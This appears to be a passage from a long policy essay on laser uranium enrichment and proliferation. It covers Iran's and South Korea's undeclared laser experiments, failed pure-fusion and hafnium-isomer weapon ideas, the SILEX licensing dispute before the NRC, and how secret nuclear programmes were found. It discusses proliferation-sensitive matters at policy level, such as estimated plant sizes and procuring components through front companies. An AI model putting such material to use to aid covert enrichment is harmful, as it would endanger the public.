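The pilot plant gives more cause for concern. The contract called only for low enrichment, but the IAEA's experts thought the complete system could have produced HEU. Iran never received all of it, because the supplier could not get export licences for some of the equipment and Iran had little success finding the missing items elsewhere. Iran replied that the equipment it did receive could have made HEU only in gram quantities. If the experts were right, export controls made a real difference, though Iran's experience in Tehran suggests it might not have been able to operate the full system.

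Public allegations brought the work to light and led the IAEA to ask in July 2003 to visit Lashkar Ab'ad (IAEA, 2003). Iran let inspectors in that August, but by then it had dismantled the enrichment equipment and moved it. Iranian officials described the site as a laboratory for other laser research and denied that anyone had used nuclear material there. They made admissions in stages during October, when inspectors took samples, and on 21 October Iran admitted the whole programme in a letter. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) found that Iran had failed to report twelve years of laser enrichment work.

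According to the same report, Iran's centrifuge programme had begun eighteen years earlier, so Iran pursued centrifuges and lasers at the same time for over a decade, with foreign help for both. It expanded the centrifuges into the large capacity it had by 2025 and put the lasers in storage. The centrifuges may have done better because Iran gave them more money and better people, but a state that had tried both methods still put its effort into the older one.

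South Korean scientists got further with fewer resources. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes three experiments in early 2000 at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon. The experiments involved about fourteen scientists and produced about 200 milligrams of uranium with an average of 10.2% uranium-235, though some reached 77%. The government said that only the institute's president had authorised the work and that ministers did not learn of it until June 2004.

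Two hundred milligrams at that average contains about 20 milligrams of uranium-235. A significant quantity is over a million times as much. The South Koreans stopped after three experiments and tried to make very little, so the amount doesn't show how much they could have made. The 77% result shows why lasers worry people, because some of the uranium had gone most of the way to weapon-grade in a laboratory. But a bomb requires kilograms of uniform material, and Livermore had difficulty getting from a good result on a collector to that scale.

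The institute had begun basic laser research in the mid-1960s, worked on the molecular method in the 1970s and 1980s, and turned to atomic vapour in the 1990s, with some foreign assistance. The uranium experiments grew out of a project to separate isotopes of other elements, which have civilian uses. This makes the South Korean case harder to dismiss than the Iranian one, because a country with a good laser industry and a legitimate isotope programme already has many of the people and much of the equipment it would need to enrich uranium with lasers.

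The IAEA already had suspicions when it asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, but South Korea refused both times. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but did not allow them to take samples, and it still said the laser programme involved no nuclear material. It acknowledged using nuclear material in August 2004, when it had to submit its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the failure to report these and other experiments "a matter of serious concern". Inspectors found no sign that the work had continued.

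### Pure fusion

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, but it needs a fission explosion, and therefore fissile material, to start the fusion. A pure-fusion weapon would start it without a fission explosion. If such a weapon were possible, a state could build one without enriching uranium or running a plutonium reactor, and most of the safeguards system would not detect the work because it is designed to track uranium and plutonium.

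The United States worked on a pure fusion weapon from 1952 to 1992 and spent many millions of dollars on it, according to *Pure fusion weapon*, a copy of an encyclopedia article on doc.surf. In 1998 the Department of Energy declassified a statement that the country neither had nor was developing such a weapon, and that "no credible design for a pure fusion weapon resulted from the DOE investment".

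The statement alone can't settle the matter, because a government with a secret success would not have announced it. But the department's critics had reached a similar view. In the same year the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), an American group that opposed parts of the government's fusion programme, warned that pure-fusion weapons would be dangerous. They might be smaller than existing weapons and leave no fallout, which could tempt governments to use them, and their fuel would be easier to make than fissile material. IEER was trying to raise the alarm and had no motive to play down the danger, yet its report *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* (1998) also accepted that nobody had established the weapons' scientific feasibility. "Until now, the hurdles have been too huge to overcome," said Hisham Zerriffi, a co-author.

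A rich and experienced weapons establishment failed for forty years, which is strong evidence that the task is extremely hard but weaker evidence that it is physically impossible. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility at Livermore started a fusion reaction that released 3.15 megajoules, more than the 2.05 megajoules of laser energy that went into it, as Lashanlo (2026) describes. This showed that fusion can be ignited without a fission explosion.

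That result is far from a weapon. The energy released was roughly that of three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT, and the laser that produced it fills a building and uses far more electricity than it delivers as light. Physics doesn't obviously guarantee that anyone can shrink such a machine to a useful size. Pure fusion probably counts as an engineering failure, but the problem is so large that no state could plan on solving it.

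### The hafnium bomb

Some atomic nuclei can stay for years in an energy-storing excited state called an isomer. One isomer of the metal hafnium has a half-life of 31 years and stores far more energy for its weight than chemical explosives, though less than fissile material. The isomer normally releases this energy slowly. If somebody could release it on command, the result might be a new kind of bomb that existing nonproliferation treaties would not cover.

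In 1999 a group led by Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, reported that pointing a dental X-ray machine at a speck of the hafnium isomer the year before had increased the radiation coming out by a few per cent. The increase was less than three standard deviations above the background, so it could have been a statistical accident. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) gives the fullest account of what followed. Collins later told a Pentagon panel that a golf ball filled with the isomer would hold the energy of ten tons of explosive.

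Other physicists objected within weeks. In three comments to the journal, they pointed out that the nuclei would have to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory allowed. JASON, a group of senior scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the work and called the result implausible and the experiment "inconclusive, at best". It recommended a proper test with a much stronger source of X-rays.

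Researchers from Livermore, Los Alamos and Argonne carried out that test at Argonne, near Chicago, with a beam about 100,000 times as intense as the one from Collins's machine. In 2001 they reported no effect. Collins replied that the design of their target had blocked the X-rays that mattered. They rebuilt the target, repeated the experiment in 2002 and again found no effect. *Search for X-Ray Induced Decay of the 31-y Isomer of 178Hf*, by Ahmad, Gemmell and colleagues, describes the team's later, refined analysis as part of the same effort to confirm the claim. James Carroll, who had left Collins's group, looked for the effect with new collaborators and did not find it either.

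Collins's group did report a stronger signal, at four standard deviations, in 2002 after moving to a large X-ray source in Japan. According to Wikipedia's *Hafnium controversy*, a separate team that the military commissioned later confirmed the effect but could not publish its result. Because nobody else can examine that result, it does not count for much against several published failures. The Russian theorist Evgenii Tkalya also calculated that the mechanism Collins's group proposed was many orders of magnitude too weak.

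DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, set up a panel at the end of 2002 to work out how to produce the isomer in quantity, although the Institute for Defense Analyses had just told the Pentagon that the original paper "was flawed and should not have passed peer review". One panel member, the Stanford physicist William Herrmannsfeldt, begged the chairman to invite somebody from the Argonne team, but the chairman refused because it would be "too disruptive". DARPA budgeted $30 million for 2004 and 2005, then cut the amount roughly in half. According to the American Institute of Physics, Congress refused a $4 million request for the work in 2004, and the committee responsible cited the failure of distinguished scientists to repeat the experiment. A later Physics Today review of the book *Imaginary Weapons* called the affair "at best, a case of selling 'snake oil'".

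Even if the effect had been real, it would not have made a bomb, because an explosion needs a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that releases its energy sets off others. Herrmannsfeldt calculated that hafnium could not sustain one. He also considered slower uses, such as powering an aircraft. Assuming Collins's claims were correct, he found that the X-rays would require more than six times the energy they released from the hafnium.

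The isomer, proposed as a way around uranium enrichment, would have been no easier to produce than fissile material. Making it would have required enormously expensive machines, and it would have come mixed with ordinary hafnium. Separating the two would have been far harder than enriching uranium, because their difference in mass is less than a thousandth of the difference between uranium-235 and uranium-238.

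### Which of these failures could better design reverse?

Hafnium is the easiest of these cases to judge. Theory predicted that the effect would be about a million times too weak, repeated experiments failed to find it, and a weapon would not have worked even if they had found it. A better designer, whether human or AI, would have reached the right answer sooner and saved the money.

Laser enrichment is different because every serious programme did separate isotopes. Livermore and the French stopped when their machines looked too expensive for the fuel market, and Iran stopped making progress when it lost its foreign experts. Lasers, materials and control systems have all improved since then, and further improvements could reduce any of these obstacles. The cancellations of 1999 and 2000 therefore don't rule out laser enrichment permanently. World Nuclear News' *GLE completes landmark laser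 technology demonstration* (2025) reports that Global Laser Enrichment was producing enriched uranium with SILEX in a large-scale demonstration in 2025.

Lasers, however, had no clear advantage at the time for someone who wanted a bomb. USEC and the government had spent $1.9 billion, most of it on trying to master the process, and a plant would have cost more than $2.5 billion. A small weapons plant would have cost less to build, but its owners would still have had to master the process. The simple centrifuges that Kemp studied were already cheaper and proven. To change a government's choice, a laser process would have to become simpler to develop and run than a centrifuge, not just cheaper to operate once it worked.

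The two kinds of failure also took different amounts of time to recognise. Physicists could see within weeks, by calculation, what was wrong with the hafnium claim. The experts the GAO consulted in 1991 were right that the Livermore process would work, but nobody knew what it would cost until the laboratory had built and run a pilot plant, eight years later. If these cases are typical, better reasoning can quickly rule out ideas that break the laws of physics and suggest promising ones, but somebody still has to build those to find out whether they are any good.

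## The dispute over licensing SILEX, 2004 to 2016

SILEX, the Australian process that USEC turned to in 1999, continued after the other laser programmes ended. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants in the United States, approved a commercial plant that would use SILEX, the first full-scale laser enrichment plant to receive an American licence. Physicists, arms control groups and members of Congress had spent years asking the government to find out, before granting a licence, whether the technology would help other countries make bombs.

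The critics said that a laser plant would be easier to hide than a centrifuge plant, and that commercial success in America would prompt other countries to try lasers. They often did not distinguish between these two claims. There is some historical evidence about whether other countries would imitate a commercial success, but much of the evidence about how easily a laser plant could be hidden was classified.

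### From Sydney to General Electric

Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve invented the SILEX process in the 1990s at Lucas Heights, a nuclear research site in suburban Sydney, according to their company, Silex. SILEX stands for "separation of isotopes by laser excitation". *Clandestine project threatens nuclear non-proliferation*, an article in the left-wing Australian newspaper Green Left Weekly, traces the work to a government project of 1978. It also reports Greenpeace's claim that the government sold the technology to the company in 1994 and never disclosed the terms. Both accounts can be true, since inventors often build on earlier research.

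USEC and Silex could not freely share what they knew because the US and Australian governments controlled the export of enrichment technology. President Clinton (1999), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer*, asked Congress to approve an agreement that would let the companies share this knowledge. Under the agreement, neither country could use the technology to make HEU without the other's consent, and Australia could do research but not build an enrichment plant. The United States also agreed not to use SILEX uranium in its weapons or naval reactors. The agreement came with an official assessment of its proliferation risks, including a classified annex. The agreement's conditions bound two friendly governments but did not restrict a third country that developed a similar process independently.

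In June 2001 the US Department of Energy classified parts of the SILEX process, although a private company had developed it abroad. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an issue of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) newsletter Secrecy News, explains that ordinary secrecy rules cover only information that the government owns or controls. The Atomic Energy Act, however, covers all information about nuclear weapons and related subjects until the government declassifies it, so in theory even a private citizen's own sketch of a bomb would be classified. The owners of SILEX did not contest the decision.

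Global Laser Enrichment's *The Evolution of Laser Enrichment and Formation of GLE* describes SILEX as the only privately owned technology classified under US law. FAS once believed something similar, but printed a correction after two former heads of the department's classification office remembered other cases. One was a privately developed process much like Livermore's atomic-vapour method, so the US government had apparently been worried enough about private laser enrichment to classify it before SILEX.

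USEC gave up on SILEX in 2003 because it thought the process was too expensive to commercialise, and decided to build centrifuges instead, according to *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* by James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment. Green Left Weekly puts USEC's spending on the project at about 29 million dollars and the Australian government's at 2.4 million. In February 2006, a Silex witness told the Australian Parliament that the company was still looking for a new partner. General Electric signed an exclusive licence that May, as Laser Focus World's *Fuel-enrichment method garners GE contract* reports. Acton recalls that few people took much notice, even in the industry, because laser enrichment had failed so often.

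General Electric merged its nuclear business with Hitachi's in 2007 and formed Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) to develop the process. Cameco, a large uranium producer, bought 24% of GLE the next year. GLE's parent applied for a licence in 2009, and GLE commissioned a prototype in Wilmington, North Carolina, in 2010. GLE had an obvious commercial opening. America's share of the enrichment market had fallen from 39% in 1995 to 14% in 2008, according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, and most American capacity had historically been in old, wasteful diffusion plants.

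### Greenpeace's warning and a visit from Los Alamos

Greenpeace published the first long attack on the project, *Secrets, lies and uranium enrichment*, in November 2004. In the foreword, the physicist Frank Barnaby wrote that if the developers succeeded, somebody would very probably use the technology for weapons eventually. He expected countries with secret programmes to find it attractive because it promised low power consumption and low capital costs. He also wrote that all attempts to stop nuclear technologies from spreading had failed, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

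This worry had been raised by the early 1980s. Green Left Weekly quotes a 1981 CIA report on the possibility of a "garage-sized plant" making weapon-grade uranium anywhere in the world, and a similar warning by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 1983. Twenty years later, nobody had built such a plant. That is a reason to trust such forecasts a little less, though the forecasters were describing what continued progress in lasers could allow, and that progress was slower than they expected.

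Silex replied that its technology "is now and always will be heavily regulated" by the Australian and American governments and did not contribute to proliferation. It added that the process differed completely from what others had tried and had "a real chance of success". The promise of regulation addressed fears of theft or careless export but not Barnaby's point, because a foreign laboratory working on its own would be outside the two governments' control.

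In February 2005 John Lyman, a scientist at Los Alamos, visited Silex with three representatives of the IAEA. Los Alamos had explored the same general idea three decades earlier. Laser Focus World's *Silex uranium-enrichment scheme may not be mature enough for practical use* (2007) reports that Lyman concluded SILEX was "not currently capable of producing significant amounts of HEU". The main problem was that the lasers of the time could not process nearly enough uranium.

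Lyman's paper deserves more weight than most later writing on SILEX because he had been inside the laboratory, unlike most outsiders who published an opinion on it. But he was describing the equipment of 2005, and he noted that a mature plant would have much better lasers. Laser Focus World's article suggests that the process might suit reactor fuel but not weapons. That contrast is doubtful, because fuelling reactors takes far more separative work than making one bomb, so low output would hurt the fuel business at least as much. Lyman had shown that SILEX was not ready for either purpose, though General Electric evidently expected that to change.

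### The case against, 2010

In early 2010, while the licence application was before the NRC, the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen warned in a *Nature* opinion piece of enrichment technologies "so cheap and small that they would be virtually undetectable by satellites". They called an undetectable plant a potential "game-changer" for proliferation. They pointed to sixty years of rapid improvement in enrichment efficiency, and argued that a small plant that uses little power is far easier to build in secret than a large one that uses a lot.

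Their argument about benefits was more original. They wrote that the size of the nuclear industry depends on the cost of building reactors and above all on government policy, and that cheaper enrichment would make little difference to either. Cost estimates support this. Acton and Silex both put enrichment at about 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so halving the price of enrichment would make the electricity only about 2.5% cheaper, even if the supplier passed on the whole saving. Acton doubts that it would, because the most expensive supplier sets the market price and a cheaper one can keep the difference as profit.

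Slakey told National Public Radio, in an interview excerpted in UC Irvine's *Laser nuclear technology might pose security risk* (2010), that both writers were "advocates of nuclear power" who wanted it to expand with its risks under control. But they wanted to stop this technology, or at least slow it. They urged the NRC to weigh proliferation when considering a licence, and said they believed this barrier would discourage companies from doing the research.

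The *Nature* argument had a weakness that its critics could have pressed harder. Slakey and Cohen based their warning on the efficiency claimed for SILEX by the people selling it. If the process turned out to be larger or less reliable than advertised, or used more energy, both the risk and the profits would be smaller. In 2010 nobody outside the project could tell how accurate the claims were. Physics World quotes an outside expert, Lester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had written his doctorate on laser enrichment more than thirty years earlier. He said only that advances might have made the work of would-be bomb-makers significantly easier, and that the NRC should therefore look into it.

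### The petition

On 10 November 2010 Slakey petitioned the NRC on behalf of the American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body of American physicists, to add one sentence to its rules. The sentence would require anyone applying for a licence to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel to submit "an assessment of the proliferation risks" that the plant might pose.

The society argued that the NRC reviewed security, accounting and exports in separate parts of an application and never considered them together. It listed questions the NRC could miss as a result: whether someone could easily alter the design to divert material, whether someone could build and run such a plant undetected, and whether the technology needed unusual components whose purchase would reveal that a plant was under construction.

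The petition also pointed out that GLE had already commissioned a proliferation assessment without delaying the project or revealing secrets, which showed that an assessment need not be a burden. It is less clear how useful the assessment was. GLE did not publish it or include it in its application, and the NRC did not consider it. According to Acton, it was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

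The NRC received 2,389 responses from the public. Most were identical emails supporting the petition, so the total is better evidence of an organised campaign than of the petition's merits. There were also 50 individual letters in favour, some from members of Congress, and two against. One opponent, representing the nuclear industry, objected that the society had confused licensing with foreign policy.

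### The licence and the refusal

The NRC licensed the Wilmington plant on 25 September 2012, while the petition was still pending. It refused the petition on 31 May 2013 and gave its reasons in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013).

The NRC's main reason was that companies have no access to intelligence about which governments want nuclear weapons or what they are trying to buy, so it expected any assessment they wrote to be of little value. The State Department and other agencies have that information, and the NRC added that they had already assessed SILEX when the government agreed to bring it from Australia. The NRC saw its own job as preventing the theft of uranium or secrets from American plants, and it thought its existing rules did that.

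This is a fair answer to the petition as the society had written it. Asking the applicant to judge the dangers of its own product was odd, and GLE's seven pages suggest what such an assessment might have looked like. But it is a much weaker answer to the underlying worry. The State Department made its assessment in 1999, when SILEX was a research project, so it could not have examined the plant that General Electric proposed ten years later. The assessment concerned an agreement to share technology with Australia, and the NRC conceded that assessments of that kind do not address domestic licensing.

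Acton is harsher, writing that the executive branch ignored the issue, the NRC called it the executive branch's responsibility, and Congress as a whole took no interest. He told The National Interest that a proper analysis might well find that the technology's benefits outweighed its risks, but that it was "crazy" to go ahead without one. Some official may have done a secret analysis that Acton never heard about, but the NRC had good reason to cite any newer assessment it knew of, and it cited the one from 1999.

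On the effect of the American example, the NRC declined to argue. The petition had said that a commercial success might itself attract governments that wanted weapons. Whether a licence would show the world that a technology worked was "not a consideration", the NRC replied. An earlier draft had said only that this was no valid ground for refusing a licence, and the commissioners had the wording changed. Such questions belonged to presidents, the NRC said, and it gave the example of President Carter's decision to stop reprocessing spent fuel in the United States. (Acton credits President Gerald Ford, who announced a temporary halt in 1976 that Carter extended the next year.)

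The commissioners do seem to have thought the society had a point. In *Staff Requirements*, the NRC's acting secretary, Bavol (2013), recorded that they told the staff to review the rules periodically in case unfamiliar enrichment technologies created new problems, and to suggest the petition's questions to future applicants as useful ones to consider. They also told the staff to explain what the NRC meant by "proliferation", since its regulations and guidance used the word in places without defining it.

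### Would a laser plant be easier to hide?

The NRC replied that it knew of no enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect. It cited the Wilmington plant, which would need nearly 100 acres and have a main building covering about 600,000 square feet and rising to 160 feet in places. The plant would use about as much energy as a comparable centrifuge plant and be only a third to a half smaller. The NRC also expected laser plants to give off "unique environmental signatures", but did not describe them.

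The fear was that a government elsewhere would secretly build a very small plant, not that General Electric would hide one in North Carolina. All of this evidence concerns General Electric's proposed commercial plant. A commercial plant is large mainly because it makes fuel by the tonne, so its size doesn't show how small a secret plant could be.

The NRC's comparison, which is more useful than its conclusion, showed that a commercial-scale laser plant of GLE's own design would need a third to a half less space than a centrifuge plant, but almost as much energy. That improvement is real but modest compared with the change from diffusion to centrifuges. The energy figure is also hard to reconcile with a June 2010 report in APS News that a laser plant would need only a fraction of the energy that centrifuges use. Nobody could say publicly whether a small laser plant would save a similar share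 of the space, but if it did, someone who could hide one could probably have hidden a centrifuge plant as well.

A better reply to the critics is that seeking equipment for a laser plant could attract attention. The petition had asked whether such a plant would need unusual components. If it needs lasers that no manufacturer stocks, a government must either place a special order, which an exporter or an intelligence agency may notice, or learn to build them. Lyman's visit suggests that getting suitable lasers was a serious obstacle in 2005, because even the inventors lacked lasers good enough for production. Iran had already failed to get some of the equipment for its laser pilot plant. The NRC answered the petition's question by pointing to the export lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but admitted that such lists are only illustrative because the technologies keep changing.

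On the other side of the dispute, *SILEX*, an article from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that a determined government might collect the components through front companies. The process relies more heavily on powerful lasers and precision optics, which have many civilian uses. NTI makes the same observation about medical and industrial lasers. The two positions are compatible if the individual parts are ordinary but the finished laser is not. In that case, the parts will be easy to buy, but turning them into a working system will remain hard. How long it remains hard depends on civilian laser technology, which is likely to keep improving. Even so, the CSIS article calls the barriers prohibitive for non-state groups.

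### Would success prompt others to try?

The fullest answer to this claim came in August 2011 from Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, in his Hudson Institute essay *From Rags to Enriches*. He was responding to a *New York Times* article about General Electric's plans for a $1 billion plant. Physics Today's *Laser uranium enrichment provokes nuclear bomb fears* (2011) summarises that article. Ford separated the two claims and took no position on whether a laser plant would be easy to hide. He thought the critics were partly right about imitation, but too late.

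Ford granted that a secret can be compromised even if no technical details leak. If everyone believes that something is impossible, rivals who learn that somebody has done it will know that the effort is worth making. Intelligence officers call this a "fact of" compromise. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had the same advantage of knowing that their task was possible. But General Electric and Hitachi had already announced in 2010 that they had made laser enrichment efficient, and newspapers around the world had repeated the claim, so Ford thought that refusing the licence would not make it secret again.

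Ford also argued that efficiency matters much more to a fuel company than to a government that wants a bomb. South Africa made the uranium for its bombs by a method that used roughly thirty times as much electricity as centrifuges do. Before 1991, Iraq was using a wartime method so wasteful that nobody thought to look for it. Although nobody had ever made laser enrichment profitable, Iran had tried it long before General Electric applied for a license, and a former IAEA inspector, Robert Kelley, reported in 2010 on allegations that Burma's military government was trying it too.

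The South Korean case, which Ford does not mention, fits his argument well. The scientists ran their laser experiments only months after USEC had publicly abandoned the same general method. If that well-known failure did not deter them, they may not have needed an American success to encourage them. But laboratory experiments cost little, and a government deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a weapons plant might care much more about whether anyone had made the method work.

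Ford also overstates how much the world had learned by 2011. He treats a company's claim that its process worked, made while it was seeking a licence, as though it settled the matter. According to a more careful account in a letter to the NRC, even running the prototype, or moving on to a larger plant, would clearly signal that the technology worked. On that view, each step towards a working factory gives foreign governments better evidence than the last, so refusing a licence in 2012 could still have withheld some of that evidence.

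The NRC doubted that its decisions had so much influence. It said that a government's choice to develop enrichment would also depend on political will, expertise, money and treaty obligations. That fits the history of the centrifuge, which spread to many countries without producing many bombs. Acton raises another difficulty for the critics, which is that Silex might have tried to take its technology to another country if the United States had refused the licence, and it isn't clear that Washington could have stopped it.

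Nobody could test the claim, as SILEX had no commercial success in these years for anyone to imitate. GLE shelved the Wilmington plant because the nuclear fuel market had declined and the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed. The SILEX project continued in other forms after 2013.

### Snyder's model

The most detailed public study of the risk is Snyder (2016). *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* modelled a plant using a type of laser process of which SILEX "may be one example". The result usually quoted, as given by NTI, is that a plant able to make about 30 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year could be smaller than a basketball court. That would contain 27 kilograms of uranium-235, just over a significant quantity.

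The main building planned for Wilmington was well over a hundred times the size of a basketball court, so Snyder's result shows how little anyone could learn about a small secret plant from the NRC's figures. It is weaker support for the claim that lasers would be easier to hide than centrifuges. NTI compares the basketball court with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres. Kemp's small centrifuge plant is a fairer comparison because it too would supply one bomb a year, and the school cafeteria he had in mind is not very different in size from a basketball court. *New Fissile Material Production Challenges* (2016), an introduction to the issue of Science & Global Security in which Snyder's article appeared, calls his assessment preliminary and suggests that the space, energy and skill required "may be less" than for a similar centrifuge plant.

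Without measurements from a working machine, Snyder calculated how well the process should separate uranium, assumed a mathematically ideal arrangement of the steps, and used that to estimate the space and energy a plant would need. Real plants fall short of the ideal, and nobody outside the project could say whether SILEX resembled his model closely enough for the estimates to apply to it. His estimate of the skill required is the least certain, because skill is hard to calculate. Iran's trouble with its lasers after the foreign experts left suggests how much can depend on it.

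Lasers remained the main hurdle in the model, as they had been in Lyman's report. Snyder worked out the minimum performance the lasers would need and discussed some that might be suitable. The analysis covers what a government could do with suitable lasers, but not how it would get them. NTI, which is otherwise worried about the technology, still expected in 2026 that acquiring powerful enough lasers would be a significant barrier for many states.

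Snyder's article bears on one of Acton's questions, whether General Electric could keep the process secret for decades. Snyder described a plausible process of the same general kind without using any classified design information. If his process is close to the real one, classification was protecting the engineering but not the idea. That protection would still have some value, because Livermore and the French failed at the engineering.

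### What the public could check

Outsiders could check much of the dispute. The value of cheaper enrichment depends on prices and market shares, and on that question the critics had the stronger case. The size of the Wilmington plant was in the licensing record. The history of Iran, Iraq and South Korea only weakly supports the argument that commercial success would encourage other countries to copy the technology, because governments kept trying laser enrichment when there was no commercial success to copy.

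Public evidence could not settle whether a small laser plant would be harder to find than a small centrifuge plant. The answer depends on how much uranium the real machines process, how much power they draw and what traces they leave, and the developers were not free to publish those facts. GE Hitachi officials said that some of the signs that would reveal a laser plant were classified. Ford noted that a study of the subject by a former director of Los Alamos had not been released, and concluded that the matter was "publicly unknowable" for the time being. The NRC was more confident, and Slakey and Cohen were more alarmed, than the evidence they could show justified.

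Despite the secrecy, experts with security clearance can examine a classified process and publish their judgement without the details. Lyman came close to this in 2005, when he visited the laboratory and wrote a paper that used only unclassified details and stated a plain conclusion about HEU. After 2010, a panel could have assessed GLE's prototype in the same way, including how easily a plant could be hidden as well as how much it could produce. In 2016 an article in Science & Global Security still called for a formal public assessment by people with access to the actual design.

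## How secret programmes were found, and what a laser plant would still reveal, 1991 to 2026

Earlier secret programmes give some indication of how hard a small laser plant would be to find. Informants, intelligence agencies, purchases and traces of nuclear material exposed most of them. The size of a building or the power it drew was rarely enough on its own. A compact laser plant would differ mainly in needing a smaller building and less power. That would make it harder to spot from above than a commercial centrifuge plant, but it would still leave most of the kinds of evidence that exposed earlier programmes.

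### Seven discoveries

At least five states hid large nuclear projects while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and two of them did so twice. The dates below are approximate. The last column gives the period from the start of the secret work to its discovery, although intelligence agencies sometimes suspected it earlier.

| Secret work | Began | Exposed | How it came to light | Years unseen |
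|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | Inspections after a war, guided by intelligence | 9 |
| North Korea, plutonium separation | 1989 | 1992 | IAEA samples that contradicted its declaration | 3 |
| North Korea, uranium enrichment | Late 1990s | 2002 | American intelligence; foreign visitors first saw a plant in 2010 | About 5, or 12 until the visit |
| Iran, centrifuges | 1985 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group named the sites | 17 |
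| Iran, second enrichment plant (Fordow) | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | 3 |
| Libya, centrifuges | 1995 | 2003 | Intelligence on Khan's network, a seized shipment, then Libya's own admission | 8 |
| Syria, plutonium reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Intelligence, including photographs taken on the ground | 6 |

Ordinary inspection of declared sites produced only one of these discoveries. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a little plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The other cases began with information from outside the inspection system. Baker explains that searches for undeclared plants normally start this way, with national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, volunteering tips to the IAEA. The IAEA then adds its own limited information and investigates.

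Iran's programme stayed secret for seventeen years, but detection was better than that figure suggests, because Iran spent most of that time on research and small-scale tests. It began building its main plant, at Natanz, only around 2000, and the plant stayed secret for about two years. Laboratories seem to stay hidden much longer than plants. Iran's laser experiments went unreported for twelve years, and South Korea admitted its experiments four years after they took place. If a laser plant could be as small as the one Snyder modelled, it might be about as hard to notice as a laboratory.

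North Korea has shown that an enrichment plant can be hidden at a closely watched site. In November 2010 it took visiting American scientists into a hall at Yongbyon that, according to their hosts, held 2,000 centrifuges. Foreign governments had photographed Yongbyon from space for decades and could see the building, but apparently nobody outside the country knew what was in it before the visit.

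The table leaves out South Africa, which had not yet joined the treaty when it built six bombs. Its government announced them in 1993, after dismantling them. Other countries had long suspected a programme but had not prevented it.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991 the IAEA visited Iraq twice a year to check the nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Thorne, who led one of the inspection teams that went in after the Gulf War, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. The Brookhaven laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010) adds that Iraq had done some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

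The UN Security Council ordered full inspections in Iraq in April 1991, and the first team arrived in May. Intelligence had led the inspectors to look for centrifuges. Bombing had wrecked Tuwaitha, and the Iraqis had stripped the buildings, burned records and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide their work. At another site, Tarmiya, inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets. Neither fitted Iraq's claim that the site made transformers.

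After the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha. Veterans of the Manhattan Project helped interpret the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be magnets for electromagnetic separation, a wartime method the United States had given up once gaseous diffusion worked.

The second team chased the magnets from one military camp to another. While guards at one gate refused them entry, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July, facing a Security Council deadline, Iraq submitted a declaration that covered electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment and revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA.

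These inspectors had far more power than usual because Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions. They still needed about eight weeks and a lot of outside intelligence to get the admission. The electricity supply at Tarmiya was a clue, but it helped only once someone with a reason to be suspicious was at the site.

Thorne also objected to people who dismissed the Iraqi method as obsolete. He pointed out that computers and particle accelerators had advanced a great deal since 1945 and might transform the old process for anyone who did not need it to be economical. His advice was to "keep an open mind and not discount any possibility". The inspectors had expected one enrichment technology and found another, and the same could happen with a process nobody has used yet.

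### The Additional Protocol and the cotton swipe

The problem in Iraq was the design of the safeguards system, which had worked as intended. Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of safeguards at the IAEA, explained in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that traditional safeguards tested whether a state's declaration was correct but tacitly assumed that it was complete. Inspectors audit the accounts, measure the uranium, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves it between visits. If a state ran a hidden plant on undeclared uranium, inspectors could account for every declared kilogram and still miss the plant.

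The IAEA and its members spent about five years on reform. PNNL, an American government laboratory, says that North Korea's case, as well as Iraq's, persuaded them that the existing rules could not detect undeclared work. The reform produced the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. According to Brookhaven's *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), an explicit goal of the protocol is to give assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

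A state with a protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. It must let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site at short notice and report where it makes or exports sensitive equipment. It must also declare research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, even when that research uses no nuclear material. This last duty matters most for lasers, because a laser programme starts as research and may go years without any uranium for inspectors to count. South Korea faced this duty when it admitted its experiments in 2004.

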